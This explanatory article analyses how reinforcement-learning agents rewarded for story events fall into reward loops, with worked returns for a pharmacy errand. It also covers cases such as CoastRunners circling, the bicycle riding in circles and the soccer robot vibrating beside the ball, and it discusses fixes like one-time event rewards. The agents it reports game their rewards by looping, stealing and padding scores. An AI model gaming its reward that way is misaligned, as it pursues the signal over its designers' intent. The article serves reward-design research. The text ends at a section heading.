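# Reward loops and gaming when agents are rewarded for story events

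## How a story becomes a reward for an agent

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical signal, the reward. An engineer usually writes the rule that determines the reward, but some researchers have tried taking it from stories instead. People describe in ordinary sentences how someone does a task, and the agent gets a reward each time it does what a character does at some point in the plot. This spares the engineer the hard job of writing the rule, but an agent can collect these rewards in ways the storytellers didn't intend, for instance by repeating a single rewarded action.

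### States, actions and returns

A *state* is a description of the agent's world at one moment, including where the agent stands, what it carries, and which doors are open. In each state the agent takes one *primitive action*, the smallest move its environment allows, such as one step left. The environment then changes to a new state and returns a reward, a number that may be negative. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions. For each state, it gives either the action to take or the probability of taking each action. Training adjusts the policy so that actions followed by high rewards become more likely. An *episode* is one complete attempt at the task, from a starting state to an end.

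Training aims at the *return*, which is the sum of the rewards over an episode with later rewards counting for less. If the rewards arrive in the order r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on, the return is

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where γ, the *discount factor*, is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 is worth 10 on the first step, 9 on the second and about 3.5 ten steps after the first. With γ = 1, delay costs nothing. The best policy is the one with the highest return on average, whether or not it looks anything like what the designer wanted.

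The easiest reward to write is given once, when the task is complete. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, 2024) gives two reasons why such a reward is hard to learn from. Until the agent happens to reach its first reward, it has nothing to learn from and keeps acting at random. And when a reward does come after a long run of actions, it doesn't show which actions mattered. The first problem grows very fast with the length of the task. If a task takes eighteen moves, and exactly one of four possible moves is right at each point, an agent moving at random will complete it about once in 69 billion attempts. It would reach a reward given after the first three right moves once in 64 attempts.

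Agents built on language models start out far better than random, but *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that most tasks still give them a single number at the very end, which makes the pivotal decisions hard to identify. In *The Horizon Gap*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,547 papers on long tasks and consistently found that a single final reward becomes less informative as tasks get longer, and that researchers respond by creating signals for the steps in between. Stories are one source of such signals.

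### Why take rewards from stories

An engineer could supply intermediate rewards too, so the case for stories rests on tasks where people care about how a task is done as well as the result. In *Towards Learning From Stories*, Harrison and Riedl (2016) built a small grid world called Pharmacy World, in which an agent has to fetch drugs and bring them home. A person would get a prescription, withdraw money and pay at the counter. An agent rewarded only for getting hold of the strong drugs will tend to steal them, since stealing takes the fewest actions. The agent has learned correctly from a reward that leaves out what everybody knows about how to get drugs from a pharmacy.

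The same two researchers ran into this again with a simulated bank robbery, which they describe in *Learning From Stories* (2016). When they paid for bringing the scenario to any kind of end, the best policy had the police turn up at once and arrest the robber, John, before he got the money. When they paid for John leaving with the money, he walked in, opened the cash register himself, took the money and walked out, without any dealings with the teller. Neither is a bank robbery as anyone would tell it. (The example is also a reminder that a story shows how a thing is usually done, which need not be how a decent person would behave.)

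*Using stories to teach human values to artificial agents* (2016) hypothesizes that an artificial intelligence able to read stories could learn the values a culture holds tacitly. In *Story Shaping*, Peng, Cui and colleagues (2023) base their argument on the more modest claim that storytelling is an efficient way to pass on practical know-how that people rarely spell out.

The evidence so far bears mostly on the modest version. Harrison, Banerjee and Riedl, in *Learning from Stories*, a longer study of Pharmacy World, showed viewers pairs of replays and asked which agent behaved more like a human. In 108 comparisons between a story-trained agent and one rewarded only for coming home with drugs, viewers picked the story-trained agent 74 times and the other 20 times, and called the rest a tie. The researchers also deleted the reward for one event at a time. Most deletions did no harm, but without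 the reward for withdrawing money, or for buying either kind of drug, the agent went back to stealing. The 213 stories behind the rewards were the researchers' own work, though, and they matched the events to the agent's actions by hand. The study is therefore good evidence of what a well-made story reward can do, but much weaker evidence that a crowd of strangers would supply one.

### From text to reward

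The usual method starts with collecting stories. Li, Lee-Urban and colleagues (2012), in *Crowdsourcing Narrative Intelligence*, hired anonymous workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, to describe how a familiar situation unfolds, such as a visit to a fast-food restaurant or a date at the cinema. They asked for very plain prose, with one activity and one verb per sentence and names instead of pronouns, because software can compare such sentences more reliably. One of the sixty robbery stories that Harrison and Riedl used begins "John entered the bank. John approached Sally, the bank teller" and continues in that style until John's conviction.

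Software then groups the sentences that describe the same thing. Li and colleagues scored how similar each pair of sentences was in grammar, word meaning and position in their stories. Position helps separate events that writers describe in nearly the same words, such as waiting in line for cinema tickets and later for popcorn. Each group of similar sentences becomes a *plot event*, a step in the story such as "John enters the bank". Discarding sentences that fit no group removes many of the odd remarks and mistakes.

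The next job is to learn the order. If the stories put one event before another often enough, the software records a rule. The result is a *plot graph*, a structure that goes back to *Story Generation with Crowdsourced Plot Graphs* (2013), by Li, Lee-Urban and two colleagues. As Harrison and Riedl describe it, a plot graph has three parts, written ⟨E, P, M⟩:

- E is the set of plot events.
- P is a set of precedence rules. The rule x → y means that x must happen at some point before y, though other events may come between them.
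- M is a set of mutual exclusions, pairs of events that never occur in the same story.

Some plot graphs also mark certain events as optional. When two mutually exclusive events both come before a third in the graph, either one is enough to allow the third. For example, if getting a prescription at the clinic and getting one at the doctor's office excluded each other, either prescription would be enough.

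A plot graph allows every story that breaks none of its rules, so a small graph can represent a great many stories. The graph built from the sixty robbery stories allows about 350,000 plots, most of them slight reorderings of one another. This variety is deliberate, because it lets the agent follow whichever acceptable plot suits its surroundings instead of imitating one particular story. But nearly all of these plots were never written or read by anyone, so whether they are really acceptable depends on whether the software inferred the right rules.

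The next step is to match the events to actions the agent can take. In Pharmacy World the researchers did this by hand. For the robbery they also tried it automatically, by giving each available action a short English label and measuring how close the label was in meaning to the sentences of each event. Events with no counterpart in the agent's world drop out of the plots. This step produces an *event detector*, which determines during training whether a plot event has happened. The detector can be a fixed rule, a text-similarity score or, in principle, a language model.

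In the last step, the agent receives an *event reward* when the detector finds a match. In Pharmacy World this was 10, scaled down for events that appeared in fewer of the stories, with −1 everywhere else. In the robbery it was 2, scaled by the closeness of the match, with −1 for every other action. Harrison and Riedl had no general method for choosing these values and kept them because they produced acceptable behaviour. The choice matters because, without discounting, an event reward of 10 offsets a detour of up to ten steps at −1 each, and a reward of 2 offsets a detour of up to two.

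This approach has variations. Peng and colleagues, for instance, use a single story and ignore the order of its events. Harrison and Riedl's system, Quixote, rewards the agent for a match and also uses a trajectory tree to track the agent's place in the plot. The version to keep in mind for now is the simplest one, in which the agent gets a reward when the detector registers an event.

### A mismatch of scale

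A single event in a story can require many actions from an agent. "John enters the bank" is one sentence, but an agent in a grid world may need dozens of primitive actions to cross the town, reach the door and go through it. The storyteller cannot specify these actions because it has never observed the agent's world and does not know where the walls are.

Storytellers also skip steps that seem obvious. In one of the restaurant stories that Li and colleagues reproduce, Mary orders a burger, finds a seat and eats. The story leaves out anyone making the burger or handing it to her, but a human reader fills in these steps without noticing. Peng and colleagues see this as an advantage because storytellers can include only the salient details and rely on shared knowledge for the rest. An agent lacks that knowledge unless it gets it from another source.

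Reinforcement learning handles both kinds of gap in the same way. The event rewards mark points along the route, and the agent finds its way between them by trial and error. This is a strength of the method, and it is why the stories don't need to mention walls. It also leaves the agent free to do anything between one event and the next, including things that make the previous event available again.

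A third difference is that standard reinforcement learning assumes the Markov property, meaning that the current state contains everything about the past that matters for what comes next. Harrison and colleagues point out that stories lack this property, because an event may depend on something that happened long before. For example, when an agent is at its own front door, walking in completes the errand if it has already bought the drugs, but means giving up if it has only just set out. If the state records only the agent's position, it is the same in both cases, and so is any reward computed from it.

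### An errand to work with

The failures are easiest to see with small numbers, so the example below is an invented errand with six plot events, modelled on Pharmacy World. The agent first leaves home. It then gets a prescription and withdraws money, in either order, and needs both before it enters the pharmacy. Finally, it buys the drugs and goes home.

Each event takes three steps. The first two are ordinary steps with a reward of -1 each, and the event happens on the third, which gives a reward of 10. The discount factor is 0.9 unless stated otherwise. Harrison and Riedl used 1.0 in Pharmacy World and 0.9 for the robbery. The errand leaves out some complications of the original, such as a medical examination that fails a quarter of the time, and it gives the same reward for every event.

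Discounted to its first step, one event is therefore worth −1 − 0.9 + 0.81 × 10 = 6.2. Each later event starts three steps after the one before it, so its value is multiplied by another 0.9³ = 0.729.

| Plot event | Happens at step | Value of its three steps, seen from the start | Return so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave home | 3 | 6.20 | 6.20 |
| Get prescription | 6 | 4.52 | 10.72 |
| Withdraw money | 9 | 3.29 | 14.01 |
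| Enter pharmacy | 12 | 2.40 | 16.42 |
| Buy drugs | 15 | 1.75 | 18.17 |
| Go home | 18 | 1.28 | 19.44 |

An agent that does the errand once, as the stories have it, earns a return of 19.44 (or 48 with no discounting).

The errand also illustrates the original argument for using stories. Suppose the only positive reward were a *task reward* of 10, given for the final outcome of arriving home with the drugs, and every other step gave −1. Doing everything properly would give a return of −6.66. A thief could skip the doctor and the bank, take the drugs in three steps and be home by step 12, for a higher return of −3.72. If event rewards replace the task reward, the thief collects at most three of the six and gets a return of 11.68, well below the 19.44 for doing everything properly.

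So the event rewards work as their designers hoped when the agent can only choose between running the errand honestly and stealing, but it has other options. It can repeat an event, such as withdrawing money more than once. It can undo an event and redo it, such as by leaving the pharmacy and entering again. It can fake an event by setting off the detector without doing what the story describes. Or it can pad the plot by choosing a longer acceptable story because it contains more rewarded events.

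## Why repeated event rewards make agents go in circles

An agent can enter a *reward loop* by repeating an event, or by undoing it and doing it again. A reward loop is a cycle of behaviour that collects the same event reward repeatedly without advancing the task. Whether a loop attracts an agent depends only on the size and timing of the rewards.

### When a loop pays

Suppose the agent can leave some state, take k steps, and be back where it started. One lap is worth

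C = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ

The second lap brings the same rewards k steps later, so it is worth γᵏC, the third is worth γ²ᵏC, and so on. If L stands for the value of going round for ever, then L = C + γᵏL, because after one lap the agent has the same prospect in front of it, k steps further on. Solving for L gives C / (1 − γᵏ). Now let F be the return, from the same state, of finishing the task in the best way available. Looping for ever beats finishing when

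C / (1 − γᵏ) > F, or equivalently C > (1 − γᵏ)F.

The second form is easier to interpret. Its right-hand side is what the agent loses by delaying the finish by one lap, so looping is worthwhile when a lap gains more than the delay loses. If one lap is worthwhile, so is the next, because the agent is back in the same state with the same choice, and it therefore never stops looping.

In the errand, take the moment when the agent stands outside the pharmacy with its prescription and its money. The step in pays 10, and the step back out costs 1. A lap takes two steps and is worth 10 − 0.9 = 9.1, so going in and out for ever is worth

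L = (10 − 0.9) / (1 − 0.81) = 9.1 / 0.19 ≈ 47.9.

If the agent goes in and gets on with the errand, it earns 10 for entering and then has two events left, buying the drugs and going home. Each is worth 6.2 at its own first step. Buying starts one step after entering and going home starts four steps after, so

F = 10 + 0.9 × 6.2 + 0.9⁴ × 6.2 ≈ 10 + 5.6 + 4.1 ≈ 19.6.

A lap earns 9.1, and delaying a return of 19.6 by two steps reduces it by only 3.7, so the best policy from here is to walk in and out of the pharmacy for ever. This gives a return of 28.3 from the start of the errand, compared with 19.4 for doing the errand once.

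The agent can get an even higher return by looping at its own front door. Suppose stepping back inside without the drugs gives a reward of -1, like any ordinary step, and leaving home again gives another 10. The agent can then start a loop worth 47.9 at step 3 instead of step 12, which raises its return from the start to 36.9. Discounting makes an earlier loop worth more than an equally good later one, so under these rewards the agent never reaches the doctor.

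Agents also find loops easily by chance. If exactly one of four moves is right at each point, an agent moving at random inside the pharmacy will go out and come back in once in 16 attempts on average, but will complete the rest of the errand only once in 4,096. It will therefore usually have repeated the loop many times before it first reaches the end of the plot.

Without discounting, delay doesn't reduce the value of a reward, so every lap with a positive total reward adds to the agent's return. Each lap at the pharmacy door gains 9, so n laps gain 9n, which has no upper limit. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides, gives a small example in which each step has a reward of -1 and reaching the goal has a reward of 100. Adding 3 for each step in the right direction makes a step forward worth 2, while a step back is still worth -1. Every round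 trip then gains 1, and enough round trips gain more than reaching the goal does.

Agents are often trained without discounting. Harrison and Riedl used no discounting in Pharmacy World, and *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the common choice when training language models, whose episodes always end. Without discounting, only the end of the episode limits how much reward an agent can collect by looping.

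### Loops that researchers ran into

A simulated bicycle is one of the oldest examples. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) wanted an agent to keep its balance and ride to a goal. Balancing alone had gone well. In *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?*, a Danish article for general readers, Randløv (1998) describes an agent whose only signal was a punishment for falling over. It fell about 500 times on average before it could stay up for 1,000 seconds. With no reward to collect, this agent gained nothing by riding in one place rather than another.

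Adding a destination changed that. In a passage that Klassen quotes, Randløv and Alstrøm explain that in their first experiments they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. If the goal is far off, a circle with a radius of 20 metres takes the bicycle 40 metres towards it and 40 metres back. The agent was rewarded for the first 40 metres and not punished for the rest. If the penalty for each metre away had matched the reward for each metre towards the goal, a full circle would have earned zero in total, ignoring discounting. Randløv and Alstrøm eventually solved the combined task.

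The story is slightly different in Parr's university lecture *Shaping* (2024), where the agent gets the extra reward for staying balanced and circles because turning towards the goal risks a fall. That would also be a loop, but the researchers' own account is closer to event rewards because the agent was rewarded for apparent progress.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known "bugs" of this sort to the form of the added reward. In one, as Parr describes it, the designers of a robot soccer player wanted goals, but goals are rare, so they added a reward for getting to the ball. The robot learned to stay beside the ball and "vibrate", touching it continually and never trying to score.

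Parr remarks that the two rewards are hard to balance, and the loop condition shows why. Suppose a touch earns a reward of 1, the robot can touch the ball every second step, and γ is 0.99. Touching the ball forever is worth 1 / (1 − 0.9801), or about 50. If a goal ends the episode, scoring is better only if the goal is worth more than about 50 touches when the robot can score at once, or about 137 when scoring takes another 100 steps with no touches. The right ratio keeps changing with how far the robot is from scoring.

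The most widely repeated case comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which describes an agent trained on the boat racing game CoastRunners. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course, but the researchers had assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and knock over three targets, timing its turns to hit them just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, it still scored 20 percent higher on average than human players.

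*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) treats the targets as intermediate rewards that changed the best policy from racing to circling. OpenAI, though, had used the game's own score as the whole objective and had not added anything to a reward for finishing. This doesn't change the loop condition, since F is whatever finishing earns. Unlike the agent in the pharmacy, the boat agent had nothing to undo, because the targets came back by themselves. A cash machine in a simulated bank might similarly be ready to pay out again a moment after the last withdrawal.

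### Why stories are especially exposed

People wrote the rewards in all these cases directly, as rules or as a game's score, and could have added a limit on repetition if they had thought of it. Storytellers have much less reason to think of one. People can immediately repeat most steps of an everyday story, such as entering, leaving, greeting a teller or paying, and Harrison and Riedl warn about actions that an agent can repeat. But storytellers don't write that John entered the bank only once, because readers already take "John entered the bank" to mean one entrance. A writer who added that John did not then go out and come in again would seem to be hinting at something. Readers assume the limit without being told, so software that works from the sentences can't extract it.

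Collecting more stories is unlikely to help, because ordinary stories hardly ever repeat an event. If sixty people describe a robbery and each has John enter the bank once, the software learns that entering is typical. In Pharmacy World, events that appeared in more of the stories also earned larger rewards, but the number of stories that mention an event doesn't indicate what a second occurrence within one story is worth.

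The plot graph also does not limit how often an event can occur. Its precedence rules require entering to come before buying, and an agent that has entered fifty times still satisfies them. Its exclusions apply only to pairs of different events.

"John entered the bank" describes a change, but an event detector may check something simpler, such as whether the agent is inside the bank. It would then reward the agent at every step it stays there, making standing still a one-step loop. With a reward of 10 and γ at 0.9, this loop is worth 10 / (1 − 0.9) = 100, about twice as much as repeatedly walking in and out.

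*ViStep-RL* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2026) compared two rewards for agents working through tasks that involve a series of images. A checker tracks which subgoals the agents have established. One reward counts all the established subgoals again at every step, so an agent keeps getting reward for an early subgoal as long as it stays established. The other is given only when the count changes. Agents trained with the second reward completed 3.2 percentage points more of the test episodes. This difference is modest, perhaps because each episode allowed a fixed number of actions, which limits how much reward an agent can get by keeping subgoals it has already established.

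The closest parallel to story rewards is in imitation learning, where an agent learns from recordings of an expert. In one version, a second program learns to distinguish the expert's actions from the agent's, and the agent gets a reward when its actions pass for the expert's. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) considers an idealized version of this program that gives a reward of R whenever the agent does what the expert did in that state, and zero otherwise. The agent can follow the expert for a while and then alternate between an expert action and one that undoes it, collecting R on every second step.

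From the point where the loop starts, looping forever is worth R / (1 − γ²), while following the expert for the remaining m steps to the end of the recording is worth R(1 − γᵐ) / (1 − γ). Looping is worth more when γᵐ is greater than γ / (1 + γ). With γ at 0.99, this holds when 69 or fewer steps remain, so an agent could imitate the expert for most of a long task and then start looping near the end.

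This is a calculation about an ideal judge, and it shows an incentive without showing how often real agents act on it. But the gap in the data is the same as with stories. A recording shows that the expert opened the door, and it contains no sign that opening it again is worthless. (Language models that earn credit for single reasoning steps have a similar opening, and can repeat steps to collect it.)

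### Larger step costs

One obvious repair is to make every ordinary step cost more, so that going round in circles becomes expensive. Write s for this cost, which has been 1 so far, and leave the event reward at 10. A lap at the pharmacy door is then worth 10 − 0.9s, which stays positive until s passes 11.1. But an event in the errand takes two ordinary steps before it pays, so its value is

−s − 0.9s + 0.81 × 10 = 8.1 − 1.9s,

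which turns negative when s passes about 4.3. Between 4.3 and 11.1, then, every event in the honest errand costs more than it brings in, and the loop still makes a profit. With s at 5, doing the errand returns −4.4 and looping at the front door returns 13.9.

The step penalty has discouraged the wrong behaviour, for a reason that is easiest to see without discounting. If an event gives a reward of b and the agent needs k unrewarded steps to undo it and get back into position, the penalty per step must exceed b/k to break the loop. If reaching the next event takes m unrewarded steps, the penalty must stay below b/m for that event to be worth pursuing. Both conditions can hold only when k is larger than m, meaning that undoing an event takes longer than moving on to the next one. In stories, the reverse is usually true. A single sentence may stand for dozens of primitive actions across town,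 while undoing the event it describes may take one step back through a door.

A loop can be the best policy even when its value is negative. At the pharmacy door, the loop has a negative value when s is between 11.1 and 16.9, but finishing has a lower one because it puts more unrewarded steps in the near future. Finishing becomes better than looping only when s reaches 16.9.

*Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (2026) shows that this can happen with no positive rewards at all. In its example, an agent starts at one end of a line of six positions, and the goal is at the other end. The five steps to the goal cost 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, while staying at the start costs 1 per step. With a discount factor of 0.9, staying forever costs 10 and reaching the goal costs about 11.4, so the optimal policy never reaches the goal.

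Raising the discount factor γ closer to 1 fixes the problem in that example. At 0.95, staying has a return of −20 and reaching the goal has a return of about −13. With event rewards, the same change makes the problem worse, because the return from a loop with positive net reward grows without limit as γ approaches 1. One possible response is to lower the discount factor instead.

*What Matters in Reinforcement Learning for Tractography* (2023) suggests that giving less weight to future rewards may help keep agents that trace nerve fibres through brain scans from looping. These agents earn a reward for steps that follow the local direction of the fibres, and some loop inside the white matter, which prolongs the episode and lets them earn more. Turning round takes several steps that earn little reward, so an agent that gives little weight to later rewards may not do it. The best values for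 this weight, called the discount factor, were mostly between 0.5 and 0.85 in these experiments, well below the usual 0.9 to 0.99, but the link to looping is a hypothesis.

Lowering the discount factor γ would not work at the pharmacy door. Once the agent is inside, the loop brings rewards of −1, 10, −1, 10, and so on, while finishing the errand brings −1, −1, 10, −1, −1, 10. The loop's running total is never behind, and from the fourth step on it is always ahead. Lowering γ gives more weight to early rewards, which favor the loop, so no γ between 0 and 1 makes finishing the better choice.

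### Larger final rewards

The other obvious fix is a large bonus for completing the task. At the pharmacy door, looping is worth 47.9 and finishing is worth 19.6, a difference of about 28.2. The agent gets home on its seventh step from there, so a bonus B is worth 0.9⁶B = 0.531B at the door. The bonus must be larger than 28.2 / 0.531, or about 53, to make finishing worth more than looping.

That deals with the loop at the pharmacy, but a loop nearer the start needs a bigger bonus, because the bonus loses a tenth of its value for every step the agent still has to take before getting home with the drugs. Getting home with the drugs comes fifteen steps after the agent first leaves the house, so B must exceed about 105 to stop it looping at its own front door. If the story had twenty more events after leaving home instead of five, B would have to exceed 9,600. A designer who doesn't know how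 long the plot will be in the agent's world can't know how big the bonus needs to be.

A bonus that large also brings back the problem that stories were meant to solve. If the bonus is for the outcome alone, being home with the drugs, the thief earns it too, and earns it six steps sooner. These are the returns from the start of the errand:

| Completion bonus | Loop at the front door | Loop at the pharmacy, after doctor and bank | Honest errand | Theft |
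|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.9 | 28.3 | 19.4 | 11.7 |
| 60 | 36.9 | 28.3 | 29.5 | 30.5 |
| 110 | 36.9 | 28.3 | 37.8 | 46.2 |

No bonus makes the honest errand the best of these four policies. Below about 80, the best policy is to loop at the front door, and above that it is to steal. A bonus of 60 makes the honest errand better than looping at the pharmacy, but theft is already better than both. A bonus of 110 stops the agent from looping at the front door, but the agent then steals. The event rewards kept the agent honest only while they were large compared with the reward for the outcome, and a bonus big enough to break the loop makes them small by comparison.

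Without discounting, no finite bonus is enough, because the loop's total reward has no upper limit. Cutting off the episode limits that total. Suppose the agent stands at the pharmacy door with 200 steps left. Looping until time runs out earns 100 × 9 = 900, while finishing the errand takes seven steps and earns 26. If the agent can see how many steps are left, it can do 96 laps for 864 and then finish the errand for 26, a total of 890 before any bonus.

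A bonus of a little over 10 is therefore enough to make the agent bring the drugs home, but only after those 96 laps. A larger bonus doesn't make it finish sooner, because an undiscounted bonus is worth the same at step 7 as at step 199. An agent that can't see the clock and always does the same thing in the same state must either loop until time runs out or finish at once. A bonus makes that agent finish at once only if it exceeds 874, and this threshold rises with every step added to the time limit.

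## Paying for each event only once

Every reward loop depends on the agent being rewarded again for the same event, so the most direct fix is to stop rewarding repeats. With a *one-time event reward*, the training program keeps a record of the plot events already rewarded in the current episode. When the detector registers an event that isn't in the record, the agent gets the reward and the program adds the event to the record. If the event is already there, the agent gets the −1 of an ordinary step. The program empties the record at the start of each episode.

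The agent still earns 10 the first time it enters the pharmacy. After that, going out and coming back in earns −1 per step, so a lap is worth −1 − 0.9 = −1.9 instead of 9.1. Entering and then looping forever returns 10 + 0.9 × (−10) = 1, while entering and finishing the errand returns 19.6. For the same reason, the agent no longer gains by looping at the front door, or by standing still inside the pharmacy when the detector checks only whether it is there. The designer no longer has to tune a step penalty or a final bonus to counter the loop, because six events can't earn more than 60 in total, however long the episode lasts.

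*Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models* (Du, Watkins et al., 2023) tests this rule in a system similar to one that rewards story events. A language model suggests sensible next actions for the agent, such as chopping a tree. The agent gets a reward when a short description of what it just did is close enough in meaning to a suggestion. The system discards any suggestion the agent has already carried out in the same episode. Without this filter, the agent learned only to repeat a few easy goals.

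A test for events doesn't by itself record which events have already been rewarded. In *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) reward agents for milestones such as picking up or heating an object. Their milestone test examines a single change of state, so it can't distinguish a first pick-up from a second unless the state shows the difference. They discourage dawdling separately, by giving an action less reward the further it is from the next milestone. Their agents completed 92.9 percent of long household tasks, compared with 53.5 percent for a standard method that uses only the final outcome.

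### The agent has to see the record

Suppose the state includes only the agent's position and what it carries. Stepping into the pharmacy earns 10 the first time and −1 each time after that, even when the state is the same. If the agent learns an average value for each move, the average for this step depends on how often the agent enters. An agent that enters five times per episode earns an average of 1.2 per entry, while one that enters once earns 10. As the agent gives up repeated entries, the average rises and entering again looks attractive.

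A picture of the scene may not show what happened earlier either. In the test grid of *Neural Reward Machines* (2024), the current image shows which item the agent is standing on but not which items it has visited before.

The remedy is to add the record to the state. *Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives* (Creus Castanyer, Romoff and Berseth, 2023) studies a reward of 1 for the first visit to each state and 0 for later visits. Without the visit record, this reward appears to change over time, and there may be no best policy based only on the current state. With the record, the reward depends only on what the agent can see. The researchers found that adding such information improved several kinds of exploration. The drawback is a larger set of states, which they expect neural networks to handle better than a shifting reward.

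An agent with its own memory could in principle reconstruct the record. In *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026) trained agents to find an invisible path and gave them a bonus for their first visit to each place in an episode. The bonus raised the success rate of one network with memory from 0.16 to 0.53, while the rate for a network without memory went from 0.06 to 0.04. Following an invisible path requires memory even without the bonus, so this comparison doesn't isolate the harm caused by hiding the record from the agent.

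### How large the record gets

The record takes little memory, since it needs one yes-or-no entry per event. But it can make learning harder, because the agent may have to learn what to do in the same position separately for every possible record.

If n events can happen in any order, any combination of them may already be in the record, so there are 2ⁿ possible records. *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Unordered Tasks* (Levina, Pappas and colleagues, 2025) gives the same count for subtasks and adds that the agent may also have to compare up to n! orders. If the order is fixed, the number of events completed so far determines the record, so there are only n + 1 possible records. Six events have 64 possible records if they can happen in any order and 7 if the order is fixed, while twenty events have 1,048,576 and 21.

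Most stories are in between. An agent that keeps to the rules of the errand encounters only 8 records, because the prescription and the money are the only events whose order can vary. But a one-time reward doesn't enforce those rules, so an agent exploring at random will encounter other records too. Levina and colleagues reduce the burden by having the agent learn a small policy for each subtask and choose the order separately.

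### Once per episode or once per training run

The program could also keep one record for all of training and never empty it. The agent would then earn at most 60 from the events over thousands of episodes. After that, only the task reward and the step penalties would remain, and theft would again bring more reward than the honest errand. Rewards that run out might guide the agent early in training, but they give it no lasting reason to visit the doctor.

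The same choice arises with exploration bonuses, which reward an agent for reaching unfamiliar states. The survey *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes how bonuses that shrink with every visit eventually stop motivating the agent to explore. To avoid this, the method in *Never Give Up* (2020) includes a memory that starts empty in each episode. The agent can then earn as much for reaching a state it has visited thousands of times in earlier episodes as for reaching a new one. *A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs* (2023) tracked both kinds of bonus during training. The lifetime bonus shrank considerably, while the episodic bonus grew for a time as the agent learned to collect it.

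It can help for an exploration bonus to fade, since the agent needs it only until it finds the task reward. Story rewards are meant to affect how the trained agent behaves, so they have to continue, which makes any distortion they cause permanent.

### Story Shaping

Story Shaping, a method by Peng and colleagues, combines a story with a reward for new events only. Its agents play text games, in which the player reads a description of the surroundings and types short commands such as "go east".

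The method starts by converting one example story into a *knowledge graph*, a set of facts of the form ⟨subject, relation, object⟩. The sentence "I drink coffee in the kitchen" becomes ⟨You, DRINK, coffee⟩ and ⟨You, in, kitchen⟩. Storing the verb as a fact records the event even when the action leaves no other trace.

As the agent plays, it builds a second graph, which describes its own situation. In the everyday games, a language model reads the game's text and answers questions such as "Where am I?" and "What am I carrying?", and its answers become facts in this graph. At each step, the program compares the newly added facts with the story's graph. If n of them match, the agent receives a reward of n × ρ, where ρ is a fixed positive amount. Facts that were already in the agent's graph bring no reward.

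The agent's graph therefore serves as the record, which the agent can see because its network takes the graph as input. This limits a fact to one reward only if the fact stays in the graph. If the program deleted ⟨You, in, kitchen⟩ whenever the agent left the kitchen, going back would add the fact again and earn another reward. The full reward also includes the game's own score and a bonus for exploring.

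Peng and colleagues deliberately leave out the order of events, expecting the agent to discover by trial and error which order the game requires. Leaving out the order also makes the method tolerant of stories that don't fit the game, since an event that can't happen in the game never earns a reward.

The researchers tested the method on three games about everyday tasks. In 9:05 the player wakes up and has to get to work, in Shopping the player buys clothes, and in See Doctor the player needs medicine. The example story for 9:05 mentions a Pop-Tart for breakfast and a shower, but the player can win without either. The researchers trained the same kind of agent with and without the story and ran test games with 20 random seeds, stopping each game after 50 steps.

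| Game | Win rate with story / without | Average steps with story / without | Commonsense score with story / without | Points available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9:05 | 100% / 100% | 16.30 / 7.25 | 3.90 / 0.40 | 4 |
| Shopping | 100% / 100% | 12.35 / 6.30 | 3.70 / 0.90 | 4 |
| See Doctor | 95% / 95% | 19.15 / 14.30 | 6.70 / 0.70 | 8 |

The researchers also recruited 30 people to compare transcripts from the two agents. When asked which agent showed more common sense, they chose the story-trained agent by 64% to 9% in 9:05, 67% to 8% in Shopping and 54% to 23% in See Doctor, with the rest ties. These percentages come from only 11, 12 and 13 judgements respectively, and the See Doctor difference was not statistically significant. People were almost evenly split on which agent's actions were easier to understand, and some preferred the agent without a story because its route was shorter.

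The researchers wrote stories for a thief, an adventurer, a thug and a "bum" in a fantasy game. Another 29 people read pairs of transcripts and picked the agent trained on the named character's story 58 to 73 percent of the time. All these agents won their games.

Finally, the researchers replaced the human stories with ones ChatGPT wrote from only a description of the game. A further 34 people judged the results and preferred the story-trained agent's common sense by 71 percent to 14 in 9:05 and by 62.5 to 25 in Shopping. In one ChatGPT story, the shopper consults a mall directory that doesn't exist in the game, but the agent still bought the clothes.

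### Manners or padding

The story-trained agents needed about five to nine more steps to win. The commonsense score can't show whether those steps were worthwhile, because it is essentially the training reward. Peng and colleagues define it as the total story reward the agent collects in a test game. According to their appendix, the score gives 2 points for each of a few events. In 9:05, these are eating the Pop-Tart and using the shower, the same two events as in the example story. A score of 3.90 out of 4 therefore shows that the agent learned to collect its reward.

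The transcripts are more informative. In one Shopping game, the story-trained agent examined the clothes and tried them on before paying. The other agent left out only these two actions, which most shoppers would take.

See Doctor is more doubtful. The narrator of its example story has a cold, drinks hot water and takes a shower without getting better, and then goes to the doctor for a prescription. The score gives 2 points each for the water, the shower, the doctor and the prescription, so half of the points go to steps that didn't help the narrator. A person with a cold might well try them, but an agent that drinks hot water because the story mentions it is padding its score more than acting sensibly.

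Most of the extra steps seem to come from the manners the reward was meant to encourage. The published transcripts show no repeated events, and the agents won well before the limit of 50 steps. But the averages don't show what every step was for. In 9:05, the agent took nine more steps to do roughly two more things, and it probably used some of those steps to walk to the kitchen and bathroom. To settle the question, the researchers would need to compare the agent's route with the shortest winning route that includes the story's events. They compared it only with an agent that had no story.

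### One-time rewards written by a language model

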